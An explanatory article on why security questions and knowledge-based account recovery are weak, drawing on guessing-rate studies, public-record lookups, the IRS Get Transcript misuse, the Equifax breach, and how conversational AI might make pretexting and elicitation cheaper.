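# Conversational AI and the Decline of Security Questions and Knowledge-Based Account Recovery

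## What security questions and account recovery are for

A security question is a question whose answer the user stored in advance, such as the name of a first pet, so that an organisation can ask it later and check the reply against the stored answer. Organisations mostly use these questions when the ordinary way of signing in has failed. For example, a bank might text a code to a customer's phone whenever she signs in. If she loses the phone, she can't sign in even though she knows her password. She rings the bank, and an agent asks for the make of her first car and her mother's maiden name. If her answers match the ones on file, the agent attaches a new phone number to the account, and she can sign in again.

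This practice, called knowledge-based authentication (KBA), confirms identity by asking for personal facts the real person should know. *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Still Effective?* (2013), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describes the underlying assumption that a person who knows the correct answers is the account holder. But the agent only compares the answers with a record, so a stranger who gives the right answers passes and an owner who has forgotten them does not. In *My Mother’s Maiden Name Is Not a Security Control*, Malik (2026) tells a comic story of failing such a check. He had stored false answers years earlier as a precaution, and he gave "potato" as the make of his first car when the file held something else. The story may be embellished, but it shows correctly how the check works.

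### Stored answers and credit-file questions

*SoK* (2024), a review of research on web authentication, dates recovery questions to 1990. Microsoft still offers a typical version for resetting passwords on work and school accounts. Users pick questions when they register and type answers of three to 40 characters. The employer or school can write its own questions or choose from 35 ready-made ones, including ones about the user's favourite food and the street of their first childhood home. Eleven of the 35 concern a parent, sibling or grandparent, so at least one other person usually knows the answer.

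A credit bureau or data broker generates credit-file questions on the spot from its own records, without the user having stored any answers. The US tax agency, the IRS, says they are usually multiple-choice and cover details such as the name of a mortgage lender, the type of car someone financed, or a former address. The user cannot choose the question or make up a false answer as Malik did, and cannot change the facts if they leak.

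Researchers have also proposed questions whose answers keep changing, such as where a device has recently been. *SoK* concludes that neither fixed nor changing questions are likely to be suitable for protecting an account, whether alone or as a second check.

### Sign-in, identity proofing and account recovery

A security question can be used for sign-in, identity proofing or account recovery. At sign-in, an account holder shows that she still controls what the organisation registered for the account, such as a password, phone or key. Identity proofing comes earlier, usually when someone opens an account, and establishes that the applicant is who she claims to be. Account recovery restores access when someone has lost the normal means of signing in. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes sign-in as proving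 "possession and control" of something bound to the account, and identity proofing as collecting and checking information about a person.

Account recovery is awkward because it has to rely on either proof of control or proof of identity. The customer who lost her phone cannot show control of it, so the bank must either accept another registered item, such as an email address, or go back to asking who she is. Security questions were an inexpensive way to do the latter without documents or a visit to a branch. Microsoft lets users answer them to reset a password but not to sign in, and administrators, whose accounts control everyone else's, cannot use them at all.

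### The easiest way in

When an account has several ways in, an attacker's chance of getting in is at least as high as the chance of getting through the easiest one. Better sign-in therefore adds little security when account recovery is the easiest way in.

For *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), Wang, Arora and Reiter tested account recovery on 50 major websites between August and October 2024. They opened or used accounts on each site, turned on two-factor sign-in (a password plus a second check) wherever it was offered, pretended to have forgotten the password, and wrote down the site's rules as logical expressions. Suppose a site requires a password and a texted code to sign in, but lets anyone holding a texted code set a new password. In their notation, with X for access, P for the password and S for the text message, the rules are X ⇐ P ∧ S and P ⇐ S. Substituting the reset rule into the sign-in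 rule leaves X ⇐ S, so a texted code alone is enough to get into an account that appears to require a password as well.

Of the 33 sites that offered two-factor sign-in, 21 (63.6%) let users who had turned it on reset their password with a single factor. That reset does not always give an intruder access to the account. If the site emails the reset link but still texts a code at sign-in, the intruder needs both the inbox and the phone. One factor is enough only when the reset and the second check depend on the same one. For accounts with one-factor sign-in, control of the owner's email was enough to get in at 44 of 49 sites.

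People rarely turn off account recovery, and doing so can leave them locked out. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) covers the Google accounts of 94 participants, of whom 76 had registered a recovery email address and 64 a recovery phone. No account reached the top security score, which required using a physical security key and switching off every recovery method, so that losing the key could mean losing the account. The scores lean pessimistic because the researchers could not inspect the participants' inboxes and rated all of them "low". Accounts do depend on the inbox, however. The SANS Institute's *Locked Out of Your Account?*, a security-awareness newsletter of November 2026, describes a fictional traveller called Nadia whose reset codes go to an email address she abandoned and a phone number she gave up. Her banking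 alerts, shopping accounts and cloud storage all depend on a mailbox she can no longer open.

Security questions have nearly vanished from this part of the web. Wang and colleagues found them at one of the 48 sites that used passwords, and that site used them only alongside email. In a 2010 survey of 150 sites, which they cite, about a fifth used security questions for resets, with or without email. But Wang and colleagues did not contact customer-support staff. A site with a secure reset page may still have a help desk whose staff can reset a password or sign-in method on request, and a caller who convinces them can bypass the reset page.

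### How a stranger comes to give the right answer

A stranger can guess the answer, look it up, or get someone to say it.

Attackers can guess answers to security questions because people's lives are similar. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, a summary of a Google study, reported that a single guess, "pizza", would match 19.7% of English-speaking users' answers to the question about favourite food.

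How easily an impostor can look up an answer depends on where else the fact is recorded. Credit-file questions assume that only the owner knows what is in her file, and that assumption was badly weakened in 2017, when thieves broke into the credit bureau Equifax. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, warned that data from such breaches could supply the answers. In 2017 NIST had already issued guidance that in effect barred federal agencies from using these questions for sensitive applications. Vendors responded by asking about more obscure facts and adding decoys. TransUnion's *How a Financial Company Lifted Authentication Pass Rates to 90%*, an undated sales case study, describes questions that a fraudster could not easily research, mixed with dummy questions to hide which answers matter.

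Bursztein and Caron concluded that answers tend to be either fairly secure or easy to remember, but rarely both. Obscure answers therefore help only up to a point, because an owner who forgets hers is locked out. If she remembers it well enough to tell her bank, she can also tell someone else, so choosing questions carefully doesn't close the third route. A relative or an employee of the organisation that holds the record may also reveal the answer.

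The usual safeguard is a limit on attempts. The IRS allows three tries at credit-file questions before the taxpayer must sign by hand, and Tangerine, a Canadian bank, locks online access when a customer has trouble with a secret question. Such limits work against guessers, who need many tries, but not against someone who has looked up the answer or heard it from the owner and needs only one. Adding a second question has the same weakness, because it makes guessing harder but does far less to stop a caller who already knows both answers.

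Pretexting is obtaining information or access with a false story about who is asking and why. The US Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act prohibits pretexting for personal financial information, whether the caller deceives the bank or the customer. The Federal Trade Commission's summary, *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, defines it as "the use of false pretenses, including fraudulent statements and impersonation". Elicitation is drawing information out of someone in conversation, often without their noticing its value. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* counts a conversation as elicitation if the collector gets the information without raising suspicion that he wants specific facts.

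Pretexting and elicitation often overlap, but a target can expose a pretext by checking the story, for example by hanging up and calling the bank back. Elicitation may involve no story to check, and the target may never learn that anything happened. People recovering an account are especially vulnerable to pretexts because they expect to be asked who they are. Nadia, still locked out, gets a message from a supposed "account support" team asking for a fee and her personal information, and she nearly sends both.

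### What conversational AI could change

Pretexting was a business long before software could hold a conversation. In Operation Detect Pretext, FTC staff reviewed more than 1,000 websites and more than 500 print advertisements and identified about 200 firms that offered to obtain and sell people's asset or bank account information. Labour limited these firms, because a person had to make each call, one at a time, in a language he or she spoke.

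Conversational AI, meaning software that converses in text or speech, could loosen those limits, most obviously cost. If a conversation costs pennies, a swindler can afford to target people whose accounts are worth too little to justify a human caller's time. That argument assumes that the software gets people to disclose about as much as a human does, which experiments have to establish. One program can also talk to many people at once, but finding out whether criminals use it that way requires incident records rather than laboratory results.

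Patience may matter more than either, because software can keep up small talk indefinitely and the subjects of security questions (pets, schools, home towns) are ordinary small talk. It is not yet known whether people disclose more to a companion after days of chatting, or lose interest or grow wary. Fluency in many languages could also expose people whom foreign callers used to leave alone, if the language barrier was what protected them. Evidence from English-speaking volunteers is of little help in judging that risk.

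This mainly affects account recovery in which somebody says the answer, and it matters only to the extent that the answer still gives access to an account. It doesn't make the answer easier to guess.

### Where the questions survive

Many services still accept credit-file questions, especially in the United States, where the questions have official backing. The IRS requires an identity check, typically made up of these questions, when a taxpayer signs certain e-filing forms remotely through a tax preparer. According to Thomson Reuters' *Knowledge-Based Authentication (KBA) troubleshooting*, the company's SafeSend tax software uses questions generated by the data broker LexisNexis. In 2019, however, GAO credited the IRS with dropping such questions from Get Transcript, its service for viewing past tax records. Consumers also face these questions when they order the free credit reports the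 law entitles them to. The FTC currently tells them to expect questions "only you would know", such as the amount of a monthly mortgage payment, from each of the three national bureaus.

Phone support still uses stored answers and credit-file questions, though codes and device checks are replacing them. UpTogether's *Why We Ask Security Questions*, an undated help page from a US non-profit, tells users that support staff may ask for a date of birth, an address or stored answers. At the financial company in TransUnion's case study, two-thirds of customers now pass with a one-time code instead. *InTouch Credit Union boosts authentication with IDgo* (Salivio, 2026) describes a US credit union that has moved from knowledge questions to checks on the member's device. The companies report that this cut 60 to 90 seconds from calls with live agents and that the share of member interactions using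 the device check rose from 2% to 24%.

Some financial firms ask security questions at sign-in. Merrill's *Help with Security Questions*, an undated page for the US broker's benefits site, explains that customers may have to answer them when they use a new computer, as a thief would. It advises customers to keep answers simple and use one word, which makes the answers easier to remember but also easier to guess. In Vietnam, MSB's *What is the enhanced security layer for savings accounts?* (2026) presents security questions as added protection for customers closing online savings accounts. According to Scotiabank's *Can I still use security questions to verify my identity* (2024), the Canadian bank stopped using them at sign-in after 31 October 2024 and instead sends a code to the customer's phone when it needs to verify their identity.

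A code helps only people who have a phone. Officials told GAO in 2019 that they still used credit-file questions partly for this reason and partly because of cost. The US health department at first rejected GAO's recommendation because it doubted that the alternatives would work for the people it serves. In 2023, it produced a plan to move away from the questions.

Schools now face the same difficulty. Microsoft will retire security questions for password resets in March 2027, saying that the answers can often be guessed or obtained by deceiving people (social engineering). Many pupils have no phone, personal email or official ID to use instead. When a user raised this on Microsoft's support forum in March 2026, the moderator Vemula Srisai (2026) called the concern valid but said there would be no like-for-like replacement and no exception for education.

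## How often security answers can be guessed

Limiting the number of attempts protects an account from repeated guessing, but it does much less against an attacker who does not care whose account he opens. Suppose a website allows three attempts per account, and 2% of users gave one of the three most common answers to its security question. An attacker who tries those answers on one account has a 2% chance of being right. If he tries them on 100,000 accounts, he can expect to be right on about 2,000 without exceeding the limit on any of them.

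*What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, Just and Matthews, 2010) describes a trawling attack, in which the attacker tries the most common answers on an account and moves on to another if they fail. The attacker needs only statistics about the whole population, whereas the intruder who broke into the politician Sarah Palin's email in 2008 knew something about her. Success therefore depends on how many people share the most popular answers.

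### Guessing rate and min-entropy

List every answer to a question in order of popularity. Write p₁ for the share of users who gave the most common answer, p₂ for the share who gave the next, and so on. A trawler's best plan is to guess in that order, so the guessing rate for b attempts is the sum of the b largest shares:

λ(b) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_b

Bonneau, Just and Matthews give the example of a question to which a third of users give the same answer, and one user in eighteen gives each of the next few most common answers. An attacker who tries the four most common answers has a 1/3 + 3/18, or one half, chance of success.

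Min-entropy expresses the success of a single guess in bits:

H∞ = −log₂ p₁

Each extra bit of min-entropy halves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret on the first try. When 19.7% of users give "pizza" as their favourite food, the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.197, or about 2.3 bits, roughly the same as for a secret picked at random from five possibilities. A random six-digit code, like those banks text to customers, has a million equally likely values and so about 20 bits. One guess at the favourite food is 197,000 times as likely to succeed as one guess at the code.

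For several guesses, the same conversion is log₂(b/λ(b)), the length in bits of a random key that b guesses would open equally often. In the example, where four guesses succeed half the time, this is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, is a poor guide here because it counts rare answers that a trawling attacker never tries. If half of all users gave the same answer and the other half were spread evenly over a million others, the Shannon entropy would be about 11 bits, yet a single guess would open half the accounts. Surnames in the United States show a milder version of this, with a Shannon entropy of 14.9 bits but a min-entropy of only 6.9, because Smith is so common.

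### Names, pets and places

Bonneau, Just and Matthews had no answers from real accounts, so they estimated what the answers would be if people told the truth. They concentrated on names because, in earlier research on about 500 user-written questions, 34% asked for a person's name, 15% for a pet's and 20% for a place. Another 22% asked about favourites, such as films or singers, which the researchers left out because they considered them obviously easy to guess.

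They gathered name statistics from a dozen countries, pet registrations from three American cities, and lists of British schools. Official sources did not provide full names, so they also collected the names on 269 million public Facebook profiles. The table shows some of their published bit values converted back to percentages.

| Type of answer | Most common | Bits, at three guesses | Share of answers matched by three guesses |
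|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, South Korea | Kim | 2.7 | 46% |
| Cities, UK | London | 4.4 | 14% |
| Male forenames, US | Michael | 5.2 | 8% |
| Surnames, Spain | Garcia | 5.4 | 7% |
| Pet names, Los Angeles | Lucky | 6.5 | 3% |
| Surnames, England | Smith | 6.7 | 3% |
| Surnames, US | Smith | 7.2 | 2% |
| High schools, UK | Holyrood | 7.4 | 2% |
| Surnames, Facebook | Smith | 8.3 | 1% |
| Full names, Facebook | John Smith | 14.0 | 0.02% |

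Bonneau, Just and Matthews found that an attacker with three guesses per account could answer the security question for roughly 1 account in 80. That figure is closer to a minimum than an average, since most categories of answer were easier to guess. Only full names and British primary schools were fairly hard to guess, and few questions require a full name. An attacker with a stolen database can test answers on his own computer without any limit, and a few thousand guesses per account would usually be enough to open the majority of accounts.

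Surnames are hardest to guess in countries with mixed populations. Of the countries studied, the United States had the surnames that were hardest to guess, while those in Japan and South Korea, which have relatively few immigrants, were easy to guess. Forenames change with fashion, and American parents have gradually chosen more varied ones. Three guesses would match the forenames of about 12% of American men born in the 1950s but under 4% of boys born in the 2000s. The name of a father or grandfather is therefore easier to guess, because older generations' names are less varied.

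Even a little knowledge about the account holder makes names easier to guess. Someone with a typically Spanish surname, for example, is more likely to have a typically Spanish forename. Bonneau, Just and Matthews estimated that knowing a person's ethnicity could roughly double a guesser's efficiency. An attacker who guesses across many accounts and can see customers' surnames therefore has better odds than in the study's main estimates.

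They also tested a defence in which the website rejects some of the most common answers at enrolment and asks the user a similar question instead. Rejecting 10% of answers overall made surnames 3.6 bits harder to guess, which cuts the success rate of three guesses about twelvefold. However, the burden falls very unevenly. The system would reject 94.3% of the people who answered "Smith", who would then have to name another relative or teacher.

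All these estimates assume that each name is as common among the answers in a company's database as it is in a census. The researchers acknowledged that they had not checked this assumption against real answers, which Google did five years later.

### What Google's users actually answered

The pizza figure comes from *Secrets, lies, and account recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015), a study by a Google team that included one of the researchers behind the 2010 estimates. The team analysed hundreds of millions of answers stored by Google users, split them by question and language, and kept only groups with more than 100,000 answers. To measure how often users remembered their answers, the team used about 11 million account recovery claims from 2013.

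| Language of users | Question | Guesses | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Favourite food | 1 | 19.7% |
| English | Frequent flyer number | 1 | 4.2% |
| Arabic | First teacher's name | 10 | nearly 24% |
| Spanish | Father's middle name | 10 | 21% |
| Korean | City of birth | 10 | 39% |
| Korean | Favourite food | 10 | 43% |

Many organisations allow fewer than ten guesses, so the figures for Arabic, Spanish and Korean overstate what an attacker trying common answers could do against a three-attempt limit. They still show how much a question's strength depends on who answers it. A Korean speaker's city of birth is easy to guess, presumably because so many Koreans come from Seoul and a few other large cities. A company that translates one list of questions into several languages gives its customers very different levels of protection depending on their language.

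Keeping Google's database secret protects each user's own answer, but an attacker can still find out which answers are popular. The researchers paid 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site to answer two of the questions, according to Adrian Colyer's 2016 summary of the paper, also called *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. This took less than a day and cost $100. For easy questions, the resulting list came close to the true ranking of answers.

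These percentages measure how often a guess matches the stored answer. The share of accounts an attacker could open is the same only if a correct answer is enough by itself. When Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues presented the work, they pointed out that Google combined the answer with other checks. They added that most companies also limit the number of attempts from one internet address, which slows trawling.

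### Why false answers make matters worse

A single guess at the frequent flyer question matched the answers of 4.2% of English-speaking users. The answers should be very hard to guess, because airlines give each member a different number, so many people must have typed something else. Google found the same thing with phone numbers, where some of the stored answers had lengths that no American number has.

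In the team's survey, 37% of users who admitted giving false answers said they wanted to make the answers harder to guess. Bursztein and Caron later described the 37% as a share of people in general, but the paper's abstract applies it only to those who admitted giving false answers. Lying actually made the answers easier to guess overall, because people invent the same things. It also made them harder to remember, as Malik found.

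False answers also mean that the 2010 estimates, which are based on census data, probably understate how easy security answers are to guess. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues found that the answers people actually gave were even easier to guess than the distribution of surnames in the population would suggest.

### Forgotten answers

When trying to recover their Google accounts, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not give the answer to their security question, although organisations have put up with weak questions partly because they assumed that people remember the answers. Success with the questions also varied by country, and Colyer's summary gives rates of 61% for American users and 44% for French users. Codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time, and codes sent by email worked nearly 75% of the time.

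Questions that were harder to guess were also harder for users to answer. About three-quarters of English-speaking users in the United States could give their father's middle name, but only 55% could give their first phone number and 22% their library card number. Only 9% could give a frequent flyer number, so that question is no use for account recovery, however hard it is to guess.

People also forget their answers. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, people answered the favourite food question correctly 74% of the time after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Most people set up account recovery when they open an account and may not need it for years. Their favourite food may have changed by then, but "pizza" is still a good guess for an attacker.

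### Asking two questions

Asking two questions is the natural remedy. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron worked out what would have happened if it had asked the two that users remembered best.

| Question | Owner recalls it | Attacker gets it in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both together | 59% | 1% |

Adding a second question cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 1%, but it locks out 41% of genuine owners, roughly twice as many as the city question alone.

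The combined figures match the products of the separate ones (0.79 × 0.74 is about 0.58, and 0.069 × 0.146 is about 0.01). Multiplying is right only if the answers are independent, and they may not be. People who remember one answer may be more likely to remember the other, in which case fewer than 41% would fail. Names also vary by region and ethnicity, so guessing the city correctly could make the father's name easier to guess and raise the attacker's chance above 1%. Even 1% is 10,000 times the chance of guessing a random six-digit code in one try.

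Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues thought the questions could still have some use alongside other signals, though never alone.

### A leaked list

Outsiders could not check Google's results because the company's data were private. Soon afterward, a database stolen from an online dating site became public, exposing 3.9 million answers to security questions in plain text. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (Golla and Dürmuth, 2015) called it the largest publicly available list of its kind. The paper confirmed the earlier findings, including that some users answer untruthfully and that this may make their answers easier to guess.

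The agreement matters because the two groups of users signed up for very different services. Users of a dating site may have had unusual reasons to hide who they were, so the share of false answers there may not apply to a bank. The leak also exposed a danger that guessing rates don't measure. The site had stored the answers in readable form, so anyone with the file could look up a user's answer and, if it was true, might be able to use it at other organisations that ask the same question.

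### Newer measurements

Google's 2015 figures appear to be the latest large-scale measurements of how often strangers can guess stored answers. Two later studies cover how well the questions work for account owners.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined 300,000 checks that Google made during account recovery in February and March 2018. The sample included only people using a familiar device or network, to exclude hijackers. People answered 22% of the security questions correctly. Many skipped the question or gave up, but even among those who typed an answer, only 38% got it right. Checks using codes sent by text message succeeded 42% of the time, and 92% of the people who entered a code entered the right one.

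By contrast, 78% of the people who tried a security question while signing in from a familiar device answered it correctly. People recovering an account have usually just forgotten a password, and they seem to be worse at remembering other things too. Google also chose the strongest check available for each account, so security questions went mainly to people who had not registered a phone or a backup email address. Those people may be less careful about their accounts, and the fall from 60% in 2013 to 38% in 2018 is not evidence that people's memories got worse.

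*A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication Schemes* (Lassak, Markert and colleagues, 2024) followed users for 18 months and compared four ways of restoring account access: email, text messages, personal questions, and trusted contacts who vouch for the user. Users preferred email and text messages, which were more convenient and led to more successful resets than personal questions and trusted contacts. The study tested usability and did not measure how often answers could be guessed.

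Software may also have changed guessing since 2015. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models could tailor guesses to what is known about a person, but it reports no measured success rate for security questions.

The guessing data are more than a decade old and come mostly from webmail users and one dating site. Customers who still face such questions, on the phone or at some banks, may be older and may answer more honestly. Honest answers could be harder to guess than those in Google's data, but they would be easier to look up. The studies also don't cover credit-file questions, where the odds of a blind guess depend on how many questions there are and how many options each one has.

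A guessing rate measures how often a stranger succeeds without any access to the account's owner. An attacker who looks up the answer, knows the owner personally or asks her for it may succeed more often. Doerfler and colleagues came closest to measuring how well asking works. They traced 50,867 checks that Google put to phishers, criminals who had already stolen passwords, often along with other personal details, through fake messages or websites. When phishers tried to answer a security question, they were wrong 78% of the time. The researchers attribute this to victims not remembering their own answers well enough to reveal them. When Google asked instead for the phone number registered to the account, which most people know by heart, the phishers who answered were wrong only 8% of the time.

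## How often others already know the answers

An impostor who already knows the answer doesn't have to guess it or get it from the owner. He may know the owner, find the fact in a public record, or buy it from whoever stole it. The main measurements of how often this works date from between 1991 and 2022, before fluent chatbots were common, so they give a baseline for judging how much harm conversational AI adds.

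### What friends and acquaintances know

In *It's no secret* (2009), Schechter, Brush and Egelman tested the questions that the most popular webmail providers at the time, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asked before resetting a password. Participants answered the questions, and then people they knew tried to guess their answers. Acquaintances the participants would not have trusted with their passwords correctly guessed 17% of the answers. People they did trust guessed 28%, according to Daily Cable's *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* (2009), a repost from *Technology Review*.

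Some questions were much weaker than the average. The distrusted acquaintances knew a participant's birthplace 45% of the time and their pet's name 40% of the time. A stranger would guess the pet's name far less often, since the three most common names cover only about 3% of the pets registered in Los Angeles. Colleagues and neighbours chat about pets and home towns, which few people see a reason to hide.

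Across all the questions, knowing someone slightly was not a large advantage. Schechter and colleagues found that anyone could have guessed 13% of the answers within five tries by using the most popular answers among the other participants. They attributed this partly to the participants living in the same area, which made their answers more alike. For example, five guesses would have matched 57% of the answers about favourite sports teams.

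The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from the acquaintances of only 32 webmail users, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted on the science blog site Science 2.0. Two people who agree to take part in the same study may also know each other better than most acquaintances do.

The owners themselves forgot 20% of their answers within six months. Schechter and colleagues found that people tended not to choose questions whose answers were hard to guess, and tended to forget the answers when they did. Google's researchers later measured this trade-off on a much larger scale. CIO's *Study*, a news report on the research, describes one remedy Schechter and colleagues considered, penalising a wrong answer more heavily if it was a popular one. Participants who had already given two popular wrong answers rarely got the next one right, so a site would lose few genuine users by shutting them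 out. This would hinder a stranger working down a list of popular answers, but would not stop a friend who knows the right one.

Romantic partners know more of the answers than acquaintances do. *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication* (Rabkin, 2008) describes a 1991 experiment by Haga and Zviran in which partners, allowed one guess each, answered 38% of the questions correctly, half as often as the people the questions were about. Rabkin found that banks were still asking half of the experiment's twenty questions, almost word for word, 17 years later.

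These attackers can only target people they know, so each has few possible victims. Those victims have little defence, however, because a former husband who learned the name of a customer's first pet still knows it after the marriage ends.

### Facts that strangers can find

The man who broke into Sarah Palin's email had to answer a security question about where she met her husband. David Kernell, the student accused of the break-in, said he found the answers in less than an hour of online research, according to CIO. Journalists had written far more about Palin than they write about most people, but governments keep records on everyone.

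In *Messin' with Texas*, Griffith and Jakobsson (2005) used public records to deduce the mother's maiden names of about 4.1 million Texans. Banks and card companies in the United States had long used this name to check identity. In the main analysis, only one name fitted for about 30% of birth records, or 2.4 million people. For nearly half of the records, an attacker would have had at least an even chance of guessing the name on the first try. Without the records, an attacker who guessed "Smith" would be right about 0.9% of the time.

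The analysis relies on assumptions about when and where people's parents married, so some of the deduced names were probably wrong. Even so, far more people were affected than any circle of acquaintances could reach.

Texas had already taken its birth indexes offline in October 2000 because it worried that adopted children would use them to identify their biological parents. But other people had made copies by then, and those remained available. Older Texans were the most exposed because the state had published parents' names once a birth was 50 years old. Griffith and Jakobsson pointed out that older people also tend to have more savings.

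Between November 2007 and February 2008, Rabkin had volunteers with accounts at 20 financial institutions go through the steps for a forgotten password. Fifteen of the institutions asked questions about the customer's account or life, and Rabkin collected just over 200 questions about customers' lives. He judged that software could collect the answers to about 12% of these from profiles on social networks such as Facebook.

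A person willing to search could find many more answers. Rabkin judged that an attacker who knew the customer's identity could probably learn the answers to just over 70% of the questions whose answers people would remember, compared with 25% of those whose answers few people would remember. These figures rest on his own classification of the questions, and he did not try to answer them for real customers. In his small survey of online banking users, only 13% said they usually gave false answers, so a true answer would often match the one on file.

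Rabkin also explained why better questions would not solve the problem. Customers would not tell a bank their real secrets, such as their medical or sexual history, so banks have to ask about facts that are "not truly private" but that nobody has yet made easy to find. The strength of a question depends on how hard its answer is to find, and Rabkin expected searches to get easier as people put more of their lives online. In 2008, only a person could make reliable use of old web pages, newspaper profiles and club membership lists. Language models can now read such documents too, so searching takes less work even if the models never talk to the account's owner.

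At the time, Rabkin knew of no publicised large-scale attack on personal bank accounts that used these questions. He suggested that weak questions might not have led to much theft because phishing paid better, or because thieves had trouble getting money out of the accounts they broke into.

### The misuse of Get Transcript

Credit-file questions seem to avoid these problems, because few people post the size of their mortgage payment on Facebook. But Rabkin noted that they work only if the organisation can get much more information from the records than an attacker can, and that this is hard to check. In 2015 the US tax agency found that it could not rely on knowing more than attackers did.

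The IRS launched Get Transcript, its online service for viewing past tax records, in January 2014. Applicants first gave a Social Security number, date of birth, filing status, home address and email address. The IRS then emailed them a code to enter, which showed only that they controlled the email address they had just given. Finally, they answered several credit-file questions, such as ones about a monthly mortgage or car payment. The IRS told Congress that it had designed these questions to draw on information "that only the taxpayer would normally know".

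On 26 May 2015, the IRS announced that criminals had used data obtained elsewhere to pass all these steps for about 100,000 accounts. The number grew as the investigation continued, and the IRS's February 2016 statement gives the results of each round.

| Announced | Taxpayers whose records criminals may have reached | Taxpayers targeted without success | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 114,000 | 111,000 | 51% |
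| August 2015 | 220,000 | 170,000 | 56% |
| February 2016 | 390,000 | 295,000 | 57% |
| Total | 724,000 | 576,000 | 56% |

Most of the successful impostors must have known the answers or been able to find them, because blind guessing cannot explain a success rate of 56%. If the applicant had to answer four questions with five options each, a guesser would get them all right about once in 625 tries.

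The 56% is only a rough measure of how often criminals passed. Investigators looked for email addresses used to try to access several accounts, and the IRS acknowledged that some of these may have belonged to relatives, tax preparers or financial institutions. The IRS also said in August 2015 that it would tell taxpayers to ignore its warning letter if they had requested the records themselves.

Staff were also not watching the service's logs closely. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported in *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016) that one user had tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours in July 2014, ten months before the IRS discovered the problem.

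John Koskinen, then head of the IRS, said criminals often have the answers to such questions in databases they compile from many sources, including social media, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Says Identity Thieves Accessed Tax Transcripts For More Than 100,000 Taxpayers* (2015). FCW's *IG* (2016), a trade-press report, adds that the thieves could find many of the answers with ordinary online search tools. They could use either method without talking to the taxpayers.

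Thieves can use tax records to file convincing false returns and collect the refunds. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer data at risk, TIGTA says* reports Koskinen's early estimate that about 13,000 questionable returns had followed, with refunds totalling about $39 million. The IRS did not yet know how many of those returns the real taxpayers had filed.

The IRS closed the online service in May 2015. Gina Garza told Congress that in 2016 the agency introduced stronger identity proofing for new users and a further check for returning ones (*Gina Garza Testimony*, 2018).

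### The Equifax breach

US federal agencies relied on credit bureaus such as Equifax to run these checks and tell real applicants from impostors, according to GAO's 2019 audit. In 2017, thieves broke into Equifax's systems and took the names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of about 147 million people, equivalent to more than half of American adults.

Get Transcript had asked for those same details in its first step, before the questions about loans. Equifax said it had found no sign of intrusion into its core credit-reporting databases, so the breach did not expose everyone's mortgage payments, but it gave thieves the identifying details they would need to look for that information.

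GAO warned of a risk from such breaches, whereas the Get Transcript investigators found impostors who had passed the questions. But after the Equifax breach, an organisation could no longer assume that an applicant who knew a Social Security number and date of birth was probably the person they belonged to. The check then depended entirely on the credit-file questions, which impostors had already passed in large numbers in 2015.

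### Impostors on the phone

Most figures for telephone checks come from Pindrop, a company that sells technology for recognising callers by their voices. Security Magazine summarises three case studies from Pindrop's 2022 report. In one, fraudsters passed the knowledge questions 92% of the time, while genuine customers passed only 46% of the time. Fraudsters passed less often at the other institutions, but still more than 25% of the time.

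Press accounts of the report differ slightly on the figure for genuine customers. Biometric Update's *KBA twice as helpful to bad actors as customers* gives 42% and describes a study of two national contact centres over three months. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters answer security questions better than customers* gives 46%, as does Security Magazine.

Across its data for 2021, Pindrop counted one fraudulent call in every 1,199. If that contact centre received fraudulent calls at the same rate, its results would mean that about 1 in 600 of the callers who passed the questions would be a fraudster, compared with about 1 in 8,100 of those who failed. Nearly everyone who passed would still be genuine, but an agent would have more reason to suspect a caller who passed than one who failed.

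Two or three contact centres cannot represent a whole industry, and Pindrop has a commercial interest in showing that questions fail. Its chief executive, Vijay Balasubramanian, used the findings to urge companies to let customers identify themselves "with just their voice". Counting known fraudsters may also overstate how often they succeed, because a caller who fails and steals nothing is less likely to be noticed. The 92% is best read as an example of how badly a check can fail. The finding that impostors passed more than a quarter of the time at every institution is a safer guide, and even that rate is poor for a check meant to stop them.

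Pindrop attributes the fraudsters' success to stolen data. According to Help Net Security, criminal groups now run online shops for such data, and some accept returns.

That could explain why Pindrop's fraudsters did so much better than the phishers in Google's study, who got 78% of security questions wrong. The phishers depended on what their victims could remember, but a fraudster with a stolen file can read out a loan amount that the borrower has forgotten. The two groups probably also faced different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

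### How much elicitation can add

Suppose an attacker can already find or buy the answer for a share q of the accounts he wants to open. If he could get it by conversation from a share e of the remaining owners, elicitation would raise his success rate by

(1 − q) × e

If e were 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, elicitation would add about 2 percentage points where fraudsters already pass 92% of the time, as at Pindrop's worst contact centre. It would add about 13 points where they already pass 56% of the time, as with Get Transcript. If nobody had recorded the fact and the attacker could not guess it, elicitation would add the full 30 points.

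The true value of e may be lower among the remaining owners than among people in general, because someone whose details are hard to find may be a private person who also says little to strangers.

Stolen data costs money and may be out of date, so a criminal might prefer a cheap conversation even when the answer is for sale. If the criminal would otherwise have bought the answer, the account owner is no worse off. The harm grows if cheap conversations attract criminals who had no access to stolen data, or make small accounts worth attacking.

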